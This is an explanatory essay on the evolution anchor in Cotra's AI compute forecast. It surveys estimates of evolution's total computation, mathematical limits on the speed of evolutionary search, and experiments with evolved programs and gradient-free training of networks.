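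Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the comparison is strange. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so if the anchor is taken literally, it should have got about as far as the world's nematodes get in a second or two. It got much further, but it was trained by gradient descent on text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much computation an evolutionary search would need if it started from nothing.

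### The cost of a world to evolve in

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere objects that Cotra left out part of the computation. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees, touches and smells, so he argues that a simulation of evolution would have to include the animals' surroundings, just as the Go program AlphaGo needs a simulated board as well as a network. He still accepts the basic reasoning, and thinks that anyone who used as much computation as evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as people.

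He could not say how large a part. The computer game Minecraft runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, while simulating a world as large as the Earth, with a realistic atmosphere, might be far beyond any supercomputer. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the computation needed to run such hardware for a billion years as 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a machine that simulates the atmosphere. Even the larger figure is less than a hundred-billionth of Cotra's total.

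These sums assume one world shared by every creature, but a single copy of Minecraft could not hold 10²¹ worms. If each creature's surroundings instead took as much computation as one copy of the game, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, because one copy takes 50 million times as much computation as Cotra allows for the worm itself. How much the environment adds to the total depends mainly on how much of it the simulation must compute separately for each creature.

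Evolution took place in a detailed physical world that didn't have to be simulated. Shulman and Bostrom reject the idea of using that same world by giving simulated creatures robot bodies. Robots move in real time, so repeating important steps in evolution might take millions of years.

Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, lists more of what is missing. Besides an environment, a rerun needs simulated bodies to connect the brains to it, and a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution explored. She thinks nobody yet knows how to specify such a space. Brains have more complicated wiring than the artificial networks of 2020, and the wiring changes during life. She suggests estimating an upper limit on the computation needed by working out how long a brute-force search of the whole space would take, but she gives no figure. This limit might be enormous, since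 evolution tried only a tiny part of the space.

### Estimates from atoms and from sunlight

The blogger Meandering Moose argued that neurons account for only part of evolution's computation, and that a true upper bound has to include every molecule. The estimate starts with 10¹⁰ people of 10²⁸ atoms each and multiplies by 10⁶ to include other life and the environment, then by 10¹⁶ seconds. At 1 FLOP per atom per second, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

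None of these inputs is reliable. There were not ten billion people for a billion years, and Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of 10⁶ arbitrary. They also consider 1 FLOP per atom far too low, because atoms affect one another and the computation needed grows faster than the number of atoms. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so this input alone could be too low by 15 orders of magnitude. The estimate is best understood as a warning that the computation needed has no natural upper limit if the simulation has to be exact.

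Ege Erdil avoided counting creatures or atoms by starting from energy. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules from the Sun each year. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that rises with temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the Earth's yearly energy could pay for 10⁴⁷ erasures. Erdil then made four deductions:

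- 2 orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero
- 2 to 3 because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- 4 to 5 because real systems are much less efficient than the theoretical limit
- 2 to 3 because most of the energy plays no part in evolution

He arrived at about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Taking all his deductions at their largest would give 10⁴³, and at their smallest, 10⁴⁶.

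Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this by replacing Landauer's limit with human energy use. A joule of sunlight reaching the Earth surely leads to less computation, on average, than a joule that a person gets from food, so they took human efficiency as an upper bound. They got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP from the whole body's energy use and 6 × 10⁴⁰ from the brain's alone, both slightly below Cotra's estimate.

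It is hard to see how they got figures as low as 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on about 20 watts does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The Earth absorbs 4 × 10³³ joules in a billion years, enough for 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP at that efficiency, or three million times their bound. To get their bound, one has to assume a much less efficient brain or leave out nearly all the sunlight. Applying only Erdil's deduction for energy that plays no part in evolution gives between 2 × 10⁴⁴ and 2 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP, close to his own estimate. The energy method therefore gives little reason to lower Cotra's figure. Its estimates may also be too low for a simulation of evolution, because a computer can use more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used.

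### Allowing for luck

All these totals are for one planet on which evolution succeeded, so they don't account for luck. Erdil estimated the correction using a model by Robin Hanson in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one planet in 10²⁰. Erdil concluded that the correction probably multiplies the computation by no more than 10⁶, although the rarity of such civilisations might suggest a factor of 10²⁰.

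Running one search for longer takes less computation than starting many, because the chance of completing several hard steps rises steeply with time. With six steps, about Hanson's estimate, a run about 2,000 times as long is 10²⁰ times as likely to complete them all. With three steps, the low end of his range, the run must be about 5 million times as long for the same increase.

Erdil also gave a reason to make no correction. If hard steps are evenly spaced, the last one should have happened about 300 million years ago. He thinks everything specific to general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, which would put it after the last hard step. But hard steps are evenly spaced only on average, so one could still have come late.

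| Change to the estimate | Size of the change | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's original | none | 10⁴¹ |
| One shared environment | adds 5 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁹ | 10⁴¹ |
| A copy of Minecraft for every creature | multiplies by 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Energy from the Sun (Erdil) | replaces the original | 10⁴⁵ |
| Energy at human efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | replaces the original | 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
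| Every atom | replaces the original | 10⁶⁰ |
| Luck | multiplies by 1 to 10⁶ | 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ |

### What engineers could save

Most of these corrections raise the total, but engineers would have no reason to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Natural selection favours traits that increase the number of offspring, and the drawbacks of intelligence often outweigh its benefits. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom add that in a very dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Where selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays later improvements that depend on it.

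An engineer could score intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder, and could step in when the population got stuck, as Hillis did. Similar mutations tend to have similar effects, so a program could learn to predict those effects, which natural selection doesn't do. Testing an animal's ability might also take far less computation than the lifetime of brain activity that both estimates count for each animal, because a few minutes of problems might measure ability as well as years of foraging.

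Shulman and Bostrom thought that such savings could plausibly remove many orders of magnitude, but found no way to estimate how many. They wrote that it could be 5, 10 or 25. Removing 5 orders of magnitude from Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP leaves 10³⁶, about a billion times as much as the training of GPT-6 Astra. Removing 10 leaves 10³¹, which training runs would reach in about six years at their recent rate of growth. Removing 25 leaves 10¹⁶, which the K computer could have done in one second. This isn't credible, since people have run evolutionary programs for far longer without producing a mind. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude makes more sense when applied to the estimate based on the most detailed neuron model, where it would leave 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 used.

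The saving also doesn't apply to every total. Someone who starts from the neuron model that needs the least computation has already assumed that most of a neuron's detail is irrelevant to intelligence, so subtracting the saving would count it twice.

### What an upper bound can establish

Shulman describes evolution's success as an upper bound on how hard a feature is to produce. He adds that if intelligent search is much faster than blind search, the real difficulty should be well below that bound. This reasoning is sound as long as the bound covers everything evolution needed. Cotra's figure covers only the neurons. It would be an upper bound on the computation only if the environment added little to the total and our own evolution needed no great luck.

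Cotra treated this estimate as a soft upper limit. She gave about a 10 per cent chance that, with the methods of 2020, transformative AI would need more computation than any of her anchors implied. She could think of easy ways to improve on evolution, such as smaller populations and less noisy scores, but she left her estimate centred on 10⁴¹, partly because she might have undercounted. For early ancestors with very few neurons, for example, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

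Even if evolution's total computation is a true upper bound on what engineers would need, the actual requirement could be much lower. Cotra's lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs in its first 32 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 17 orders of magnitude below evolution's total. She supposed that engineers would need about a thousand times as much as the brain, or 10²⁷ FLOP, but doubted that this would be enough. The largest training runs have now reached about 10²⁷ FLOP.

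The bound also applies only to a search at least as good as nature's. An evolutionary program with a small population, a poor encoding or a misleading fitness function could use 10⁴¹ FLOP and produce nothing of interest. Selection also has mathematical limits on how much it can achieve in each generation.

Marius Hobbhahn argued that the evolution anchor should have a weight of only 3 per cent in the forecast, rather than the 10 per cent Cotra gave it, because he thought evolutionary algorithms perform much worse than gradient descent.

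### Yudkowsky's objection and the record since 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise his argument, progress in AI depends on new kinds of algorithm, and those that succeed may be nothing like the algorithms of 2020. Nobody could have turned ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, into GPT-3 by giving it more computing power. If so, the amount of computation that brains or evolution used has little to do with how much a future program will need. Yudkowsky expected the new algorithms to arrive sooner than Cotra's forecast implied, because people would be looking for them.

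Carl Shulman and others replied that faster hardware has driven most of the improvement in algorithms. On this view, researchers find the best methods for a given amount of computing fairly soon after it becomes available, so computation is still reasonable to measure.

Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten mostly sides with Cotra on this point. He finds that progress since 2020 has come largely from bigger data centres and steady gains in efficiency. The one notable break came when models began to do more computing while answering, but he considers it too small to be the kind of shift he took Yudkowsky to mean. Yudkowsky was right, however, that Cotra's forecast, centred on the 2050s, was too late; it now looks off by about twenty years.

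Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She based it mainly on a study of image classifiers, and said that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but it has improved by about 200 per cent. Because of this and smaller errors, she underestimated the growth of "effective" computation, which accounts for both the amount of computing and how efficiently it is used. It grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 she had predicted.

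At the measured rate, even the most distant anchor would be reached much sooner than expected. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Effective computation would take 32 years to rise from there to 10⁴¹ FLOP at the expected rate, but less than 18 at the measured rate. Computing has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, so slightly more than half of the 18 orders of magnitude would come from more computing and the rest from better algorithms. The final training run would therefore perform about 10³³ actual operations rather than 10⁴¹.

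The retrospective is only weak evidence for the evolution anchor. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the one based on the human brain, with tasks lasting hours to days, hardly changes the forecast. Cotra's method could therefore have done just as well even if her figure for evolution had been wrong by many orders of magnitude.

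## What mathematics says about the speed of evolutionary search

The totals for natural history describe a search that succeeded once, so they don't show how slow such a search has to be. Mathematics provides part of the answer. The speed of an evolutionary search depends on how many parameters it has to set, how much information each round of selection supplies, and how good solutions are distributed among bad ones. Every theorem about this speed rests on assumptions that animals and computer programs meet to different degrees.

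### Random steps in many dimensions

Gradient descent steps directly against the gradient, the list of slopes for a network's *n* parameters, while a mutation steps in a random direction.

Let *g* be the gradient and *u* a random direction, drawn as an arrow of length 1. The slope along *u* is the length of *g* times the cosine of the angle between the two. Turn the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient. The component of *u* on that axis is then the cosine. The squares of all *n* components add up to 1, and a random arrow favours no axis over another, so each square averages 1/*n*. Therefore

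average squared slope along *u* = |*g*|² ÷ *n*

The squared slope in the direction of a random mutation is, on average, a third of the squared gradient with three parameters and a billionth with 10⁹. In the larger case, the slope is typically about 32,000 times gentler than the steepest one.

If the error curves upwards equally in all directions, the best step along a line lowers it by the squared slope divided by twice the curvature. A random downhill step of ideal length therefore lowers the error, on average, by a billionth as much as a gradient step. Backpropagation takes about three times as much computation as scoring the network once, which is very little compared with a factor of a billion.

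Scoring more copies helps, but how much depends on how the scores are used. The best of a million random mutations captures only about 24 billionths of the squared gradient, because the largest of a million random draws is only about five times the typical one. An evolution strategy that combines all million scores captures about a thousandth, some 40,000 times as much. It would still have to score roughly as many copies as the network has parameters to come close to matching a single gradient.

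All this assumes that every direction matters equally. Suppose instead that the error depends on only *k* combinations of the parameters. Then only the part of a mutation that lies in those *k* dimensions has any effect. That part is small when *n*, the total number of parameters, is large, but the search can make the whole mutation larger to compensate, because movement in the other directions changes nothing. Within the *k* dimensions the mutation's direction is still random, so the search is slower than gradient descent by a factor of *k*, regardless of *n*. If *k* is 1,000, the search is a thousand times slower, even for a billion-parameter network.

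Researchers call *k* the effective dimension. It could well be low in large networks, because many settings of the weights give nearly the same outputs, but it depends on the network and task, and researchers can measure it only by experiment. An indirect encoding can lower the dimension by design. If a genotype of 1,000 numbers builds the whole network, mutation searches 1,000 dimensions however many connections the network has. The search can succeed only if those numbers can describe a good network.

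### How many bits selection adds

*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes selection as taking information from the environment and coding it into DNA. Suppose that one wolf in ten carries a certain allele, or version of a gene. Without selection, the allele would have a one in ten chance of eventually spreading to all wolves. Selection that makes this certain adds log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, of information. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths this takes, known as the cost of selection, does not depend on how strong the selection is, and Motoo Kimura pointed out that this cost is exactly the information gained.

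The limited number of deaths in each generation limits how much information selection can provide. If half of each generation dies because it is less fit, one in two individuals is selected, which provides one bit of information. On this reasoning, a whole species would gain about one bit per generation, however long its genome.

The physicist David MacKay showed in 2003 that recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, can raise this rate to the order of the square root of the genome's size. In his model a genome has *G* sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The better half of each generation breeds. If *G* is one million, random genomes have 500,000 good sites, give or take about 500, and the better half average about 400 more than the whole population. Their offspring inherit a mixture of sites, which keeps the higher average and restores the spread, so the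 next generation can gain about as much again. Both the spread and the gain grow with √*G*. With a million sites, the population gets nearly every site right in two or three thousand generations, or several hundred bits per generation.

Without recombination, each offspring copies one parent and adds a few mutations, most of them harmful. Good mutations that arise in different lineages compete instead of combining. Once one lineage has taken over, little variation remains, and the information gained falls to about one bit per generation. MacKay's faster rate requires that each site contributes to fitness separately and that the population is large enough not to lose good versions by chance.

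Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They define information by comparing where a population ends up with selection and where it would end up without it. If selection dictates one letter of DNA, it has added 2 bits; if it only tilts the odds, it has added less. Their bound is

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

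Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce. An individual's relative fitness *w* is its expected number of offspring divided by the population average, and *C* is the average of *w* × log₂(*w*) across the population. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, *C* is 1 bit. If half leaves 10 per cent more than average and half leaves 10 per cent less, *C* is 0.007 bits.

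The older limits had no factor of *N* because they assumed selection strong enough to make its outcome certain. If only carriers of a new allele may breed, the allele takes over in one generation, and selection gains one bit per unit of cost. A slight advantage only improves the allele's odds of spreading by chance, but it can gain up to *N* bits per unit of cost. Most of the cost of strong selection goes into how fast the allele spreads, which makes no difference to the final genome. Weak selection can also preserve information at low cost. Hledík and his colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each. Selection maintained less than a tenth of a bit at each site but 88 bits in total, at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation.

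For a human-like population, they take an effective size of 10⁴, two parents and a cost of 0.03, which gives

2 × 10⁴ × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

In a million generations that would be 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity. By the paper's formula, a cost of 0.03 means that expected family sizes typically differ from the average by about 20 per cent. The paper prints a smaller variance, which does not fit the formula. In the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each, selection at the same cost could have added at most about 18 megabytes to the human genome. The older limit would have allowed less than one kilobyte.

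Hledík and colleagues doubt that selection ever accumulated information this quickly. Some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changes in the environment would have reversed some of the gains. So the 18 megabytes is an upper limit. It is large enough for selection to have reshaped the human brain considerably, but it doesn't show how much selection actually changed the brain.

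The number of candidates scored is the natural measure of an evolutionary program's work, and the bound grows in proportion to it. If the program breeds from the better half, *C* is 1, and it can gain at most two bits per candidate. Such a search would therefore need at least 500 million evaluations to supply a network with 10⁹ bits. Discarding more candidates raises *C*, but beyond a certain point it slows long-term progress because the population loses diversity. Using the size of each score as well as the ranking supplies more bits, though never more than the score contains. Turing made the same point about teaching by rewards.

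### What can evolve from a score alone

Computer scientists judge the speed of a search by how its running time grows with the size of the problem. If the time grows as a fixed power of the size, they call the growth polynomial and usually treat the search as feasible. For a problem with *n* = 100 variables, a search that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one with exponential growth that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

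*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) uses this distinction to define what can evolve "without any need for unlikely events to occur". For example, a cell may follow a rule for whether to make a protein, depending on which of *n* other proteins are present. The ideal rule is the one that would serve the organism best. The actual rule scores +1 each time it agrees with the ideal and −1 each time it disagrees, and its fitness is its average score. In each generation, selection can compare only a polynomial number of mutants, each on a polynomial number of experiences. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if, from any starting rule, mutation and selection reliably get close to the ideal in a polynomial number of generations.

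Suppose the ideal rule is "make it when proteins 1 and 4 are both present", and each protein is present half the time. A cell that starts with "2 and 3" scores 0.25. A mutation that swaps 3 for 1 raises the score to 0.5, and then swapping 2 for 4 raises it to 1. Valiant proved that rules of this type are evolvable when all combinations of inputs are equally common. There are only about *n*² ways to add, drop or swap one protein, so a moderate population can try them all.

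Suppose the ideal is "make it when an odd number of proteins 1, 3 and 4 are present". A cell that applies the same rule to any other set of proteins, such as 1 and 3, agrees with the ideal exactly half the time and scores 0. Selection therefore has no partial success to favour until a mutation produces the right set, and with 100 proteins there are about 10³⁰ sets. Rules of this kind, called parity functions, are therefore not evolvable. Yet an ordinary program can find the right set from little more than 100 individual examples, by treating each as an equation and solving them together.

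Valiant restricted evolution to overall scores because the relation between genotype and phenotype may be extremely complicated, and mutation and selection involve no understanding of it. The parity example therefore shows that a search can take exponentially longer because it lacks information that a learner with access to the examples would have.

Vitaly Feldman then proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a certain restricted learner can learn. This learner sees no examples and can only propose a function and receive a rough estimate of how well it matches the target on average. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to targets that change gradually. The restriction on the learner is severe enough that even linear separators are not evolvable if the method has to work for every distribution of inputs, a result that *Computational Bottlenecks for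 Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) attributes to Feldman. A linear separator compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, much as one unit of a neural network does.

The result depends on how one measures fitness. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, considers organisms that give graded answers and lose fitness in proportion to the square of their error. Evolution can then match a stronger learner that may request any statistic about the examples. If the distribution of inputs is fixed, it can do so without fitness ever falling. Feldman notes that the procedure is closely related to a form of gradient descent. An engineer can therefore make more functions evolvable by replacing right-or-wrong marks with graded ones. Parity still cannot evolve, and it is also hard to learn by gradient descent when each slope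 is an average over many examples.

Feldman and Valiant called evolution "nothing other than a constrained form of computational learning". If they are right, anything that evolves in Valiant's sense could also be learned in polynomial time by other means, and evolution has no special power that might justify the resources it uses. But the theory covers only a single target. Valiant suggests that life evolved in many stages, with earlier results and a favorable environment making each new target evolvable. He does not estimate how often such conditions occur.

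Some of the difficulty may also shift between evolution and the brain. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines theories in which people act quickly because evolution equipped them with well-adapted shortcuts. It proves that, for three such theories, no polynomial-time procedure, including random mutation and selection, can reliably find the shortcuts. Selecting for general problem-solving ability is tractable in the same framework, but the brain then has to do the hard computation.

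### Flat ground and winding paths

Biologists often picture the space of genomes as a landscape in which height represents fitness. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues studied a landscape that is flat except for one broad peak. A population wanders across it by random mutation until it comes within a given distance of a target DNA sequence.

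There are four letters, so a random sequence differs from the target at about three quarters of its positions. The search takes polynomial time if the peak extends at least that far, but the expected time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence if the peak is any narrower. For example, if a gene of 1,000 letters is wrong in 100 places, nine out of ten mutations spoil a correct letter. One in ten hits a wrong letter, and a third of those correct it, so the next mutation is 27 times as likely to lead away from the target as towards it.

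Running a polynomial number of independent searches still leaves only a tiny chance of success when they start far from the target. Recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length, which is too little to make exponential time polynomial.

Chatterjee and his colleagues found that the search time grows polynomially with gene length if some process keeps producing fresh starting points a fixed number of mutations from the target. Duplication of a similar gene might do this. If each starting point is two letters away from the target in a gene of 1,000 letters, the chance that the next two mutations are the right ones is about one in 4.5 million, so a few million attempts should produce a success. Doubling the gene's length only quadruples the number of attempts needed. Engineers can easily supply such starting points by saving a promising candidate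 and restarting from it as often as they like.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2014) objects that one can build a mathematical landscape to produce almost any search time, and that only experiments can show which landscapes occur in nature. In experiments and detailed simulations, sophisticated new functions have evolved within a few thousand generations. He thinks Chatterjee et al. show only that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. This is a fair complaint about the paper's biology, but the theorem is still useful for designing a fitness function, since it shows that more computers will not fix a search that gives no credit for partial success.

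In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), Artem Kaznatcheev challenged the usual assumption that natural selection quickly reaches at least a local peak, a genotype that no single mutation can improve. Selection can be slow because of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. On what he calls semismooth fitness landscapes, a mutation may help in one genome and harm in another, but there is only one peak, and a short uphill route leads to it from every genotype. A population that always adopts the fittest available mutant can miss this route and follow a long, winding path instead.

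| Interacting sites in the genome | Shortest uphill route, at most (mutations) | Winding path (mutations) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 60 | 60 | 2.1 × 10⁹ |
| 120 | 120 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

With 120 sites and a new mutation taking over the population every second, the climb would take about 73 billion years, more than five times the age of the universe.

Other landscapes are harder to search. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studied a standard model in which each gene interacts with a fixed number of others. Even when each gene interacts with only two others, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. If a widely believed but unproved conjecture about local search is true, no process can quickly find a local peak on all such landscapes. This limit would also apply to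 gradient descent and a human designer, so the result gives no reason to prefer either of them to evolution.

These are worst cases, and Kaznatcheev does not claim that they are common in nature. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons prove in *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) that other patterns of interaction are easy. If the interactions form a tree, with no closed loops, the length of every uphill path grows at most with the square of the number of genes, so 120 genes would take thousands of mutations at most. Two measurements in yeast illustrate the possible range. None of 981 single mutations improved one RNA gene, so it seems to be at a peak. Two of 207 mutations clearly improved another RNA gene, and Kaznatcheev suggests that its landscape may be hard. A recent change in the yeast's surroundings could also explain why that gene is not at a peak.

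For someone trying to build an intelligence, reaching the exact peak is not very important. A population on a long, winding path toward a peak still gets fitter along the way. Kaznatcheev uses this to explain why bacteria in a long-running experiment keep improving in a constant environment. Similarly, a machine could be highly intelligent and still have millions of possible improvements left.

A more familiar worry is that evolution gets stuck on a low fitness peak. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. One study it covers looked at five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. The mutations could occur in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. Much larger surveys have since found landscapes with many peaks where evolution still reaches high fitness.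 In one bacterial enzyme, nearly all the high peaks can be reached from the same very large set of starting genotypes.

Part of the reason is that more dimensions allow more detours. If fitness is assigned completely at random to long sequences of DNA, an average peak can be reached by going uphill from about 53 per cent of all genotypes. So having many dimensions weakens each random step but also makes it harder to get trapped. But a population may not take a path that exists. In one model, allowing more variants at each site created more paths to the highest peak but made populations less likely to reach it. Srivastava and colleagues also warn against applying Kaznatcheev's results directly to nature, because nobody knows whether such landscapes exist there and the models simplify evolution drastically.

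### Could evolution have tested all the combinations?

Hillis raises a similar problem, without theorems, in Web of Stories' *Nature*. He says biologists usually calculate how fast genes spread as if each gene had its own value, although the interesting results come from combinations of genes. He believes a couple of billion years is too short to check all the combinations needed for something complicated, and calls this "a fundamental hole in the story".

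He is certainly right that evolution did not check them all. Two hundred genes with two versions each can be combined in about 10⁶⁰ ways. Even if there had always been as many microbes as there are today, dividing every 20 minutes for 3.5 billion years, fewer than 10⁴⁵ would ever have lived.

But selection need not test whole combinations if each correct gene helps on its own. Suppose that in every round each wrong gene has an even chance of being corrected and each correct one stays. All 200 will be right after about nine rounds, and doubling the number of genes adds only one more round. Wilke cites a 2010 proof by Herbert Wilf and Warren Ewens that search times on smooth landscapes grow logarithmically in this way. The example favors evolution by assuming that selection tests every gene at once and never loses a correct one. In MacKay's slower model, getting 200 genes right would still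 take only a few dozen generations. Hillis grants that a path of simple improvements from a bacterium to a person is possible, but suspects that something more is going on.

His own explanation is modularity. He thinks nature works like an engineer, using modules that affect one another only through limited interfaces. Evolution can then improve the inside of one module without disturbing the rest, while the interfaces change slowly. If the 200 genes form 40 modules of five, each module has only 32 combinations, and testing the modules separately takes 1,280 trials instead of 10⁶⁰. This works only if an improvement in one module raises fitness regardless of the state of the others. Limiting each gene to a few interaction partners is not enough, because in the standard model small groups of genes can still form traps that block almost every long uphill path. Escaping such a trap takes several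 simultaneous mutations, which is feasible in a module of five genes but not in one of fifty.

The origin of modules also needs explaining. Richard Watson, in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, argues that past selection can improve the variation on which later selection acts, which biologists call the evolution of evolvability. (He is not the Watson who revised the hard-steps model.) If an animal's front and back legs vary independently, it needs several mutations to become taller, and the intermediate stages may be lopsided and less fit. If the legs vary together, one mutation may be enough. Genes that regulate other genes determine which parts vary together, and these regulatory genes also evolve. In Watson's computer models, selection changes the connections between genes in the direction that raises fitness, much as training changes the connections in a neural network.

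If this is right, evolution can reduce the effective dimension of its search, because coordinated mutations explore a few useful directions instead of thousands of useless ones. This involves no foresight, and it helps only while new problems resemble old ones. For example, a species whose mutations tend to keep its legs matched in length will less easily evolve a kangaroo's short forelegs and long hind legs.

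### Limits for animals and limits for programs

| Result | Main assumption | Does it bind animals? | Does it bind artificial evolution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random step captures 1/*n* of the squared gradient | Every direction matters equally | Only loosely, as genomes change in discrete steps | Yes, when a program perturbs weights at random |
| About one bit per generation | No recombination, or very strong selection | Mainly asexual species | Mainly programs that only mutate copies |
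| At most *k* × *N* × *C* bits per generation | Information enters only through unequal reproduction | Yes | Yes, if selection is the only feedback |
| Parity cannot evolve | Only rough average scores are available | Yes, within Valiant's model | Yes, unless the program uses individual examples |
| Exponential time on flat ground | No credit for partial success | Only where nature offers none | Only if the fitness function offers none |
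| Exponentially long climbs to a peak | Worst-case interactions between genes | Unknown | Possible, but a good result need not be a peak |

Some restrictions apply only to biological evolution. Selection cannot kill so many individuals that the species dies out, and a human mother can have only so many children, which limits how unequal reproduction can be. A program can discard 99 per cent of its candidates without risking extinction, and can copy the best one a million times. It can also keep every candidate it has ever scored, whereas an animal population that loses a useful allele usually has to wait for the same mutation to happen again. Animals cannot combine useful genes from distant species by breeding, while a programmer can combine any two candidates that share an encoding.

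An engineer can avoid several of the other limits by giving up pure evolutionary search. Gradient descent removes the slowdown that comes with more dimensions, and a program that reads individual examples can learn parity. Graded scores, restarts and a compact encoding keep the evolutionary loop but make the search problem easier.

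## Experiments that evolve programs and train networks without gradients

In theory, evolutionary search can fail completely when partial success is not rewarded, and it slows down as the number of directions of change that affect performance grows. Experiments with small evolved programs support the first prediction. Since 2025, researchers have used random changes to improve language models with billions of weights, although the predicted slowdown once seemed to rule out training large networks without gradients.

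### Programs evolved from almost nothing

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes experiments in Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. A program got extra processor time, and so copied itself faster, if it could perform any of nine logic functions on the numbers it was given. The hardest, called EQU, compares two binary numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The programs had only one built-in logic instruction, and EQU needs at least five uses of it in the right combination. The first program in Avida could only copy itself, whereas Hillis had started his sorting programs with half of a good human design.

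EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU and not the eight simpler functions, it evolved in none of 50. No particular simpler function was essential, so EQU could evolve by several routes. The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but those mutations worked only because of parts that had evolved earlier for other purposes. Some of the mutations leading to EQU were harmful when they occurred.

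The experiment shows that a complex function can evolve from simpler ones without anyone designing it. But the researchers chose which functions to reward, and without those rewards the complex function did not evolve. Evolving intelligence would require a similar series of rewarded steps, and nobody has a reliable list of them.

*AutoML-Zero*, by Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), evolved programs that learn. Each candidate had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction, and updated the memory after each example. All three began empty. Mutations added, removed or altered basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two lists of numbers, and the score was accuracy on small image-recognition tasks. One run went through on the order of a trillion candidates. The search found a simple linear model, then gradient descent to train it, and eventually a two-layer network with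 refinements that researchers had also invented, such as averaging the weights over time. The best program classified about 84 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 82 per cent for a standard two-layer network.

An evolutionary search that started from nothing arrived at gradient descent. This counts somewhat against Byrnes's view that people rather than automated search will design learning algorithms. However, people had already invented the main ideas it found, and the researchers had chosen a set of operations in which gradient descent is a short program. The search also had to find only a few dozen instructions, which is a much smaller search than setting the weights of a large network directly.

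### How an evolution strategy works

Evolution strategies search the weights themselves. In each round, the program scores *N* randomly changed copies of a network and moves the original according to their scores:

new weights = old weights + *α* × (1/*N*) × (*Z*₁*ε*₁ + *Z*₂*ε*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ*ε*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

Here *ε*₁ is the list of random numbers, one per weight, that produced the first copy. *Z*₁ is that copy's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, and *α* sets the step size.

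Suppose three copies answer 20, 50 and 80 per cent of some questions correctly. Their standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the random numbers for one weight were −0.5, 1.0 and 0.7, the products of score and random number average 0.49, so the weight goes up. With *α* at 0.0005, a typical value for a language model, it rises by about 0.00025.

The method is easy to spread over many machines. A computer can regenerate a list of random numbers from a short seed, so the machines need to exchange only seeds and scores. The method also saves memory, because it doesn't have to store anything for a backward pass through the network.

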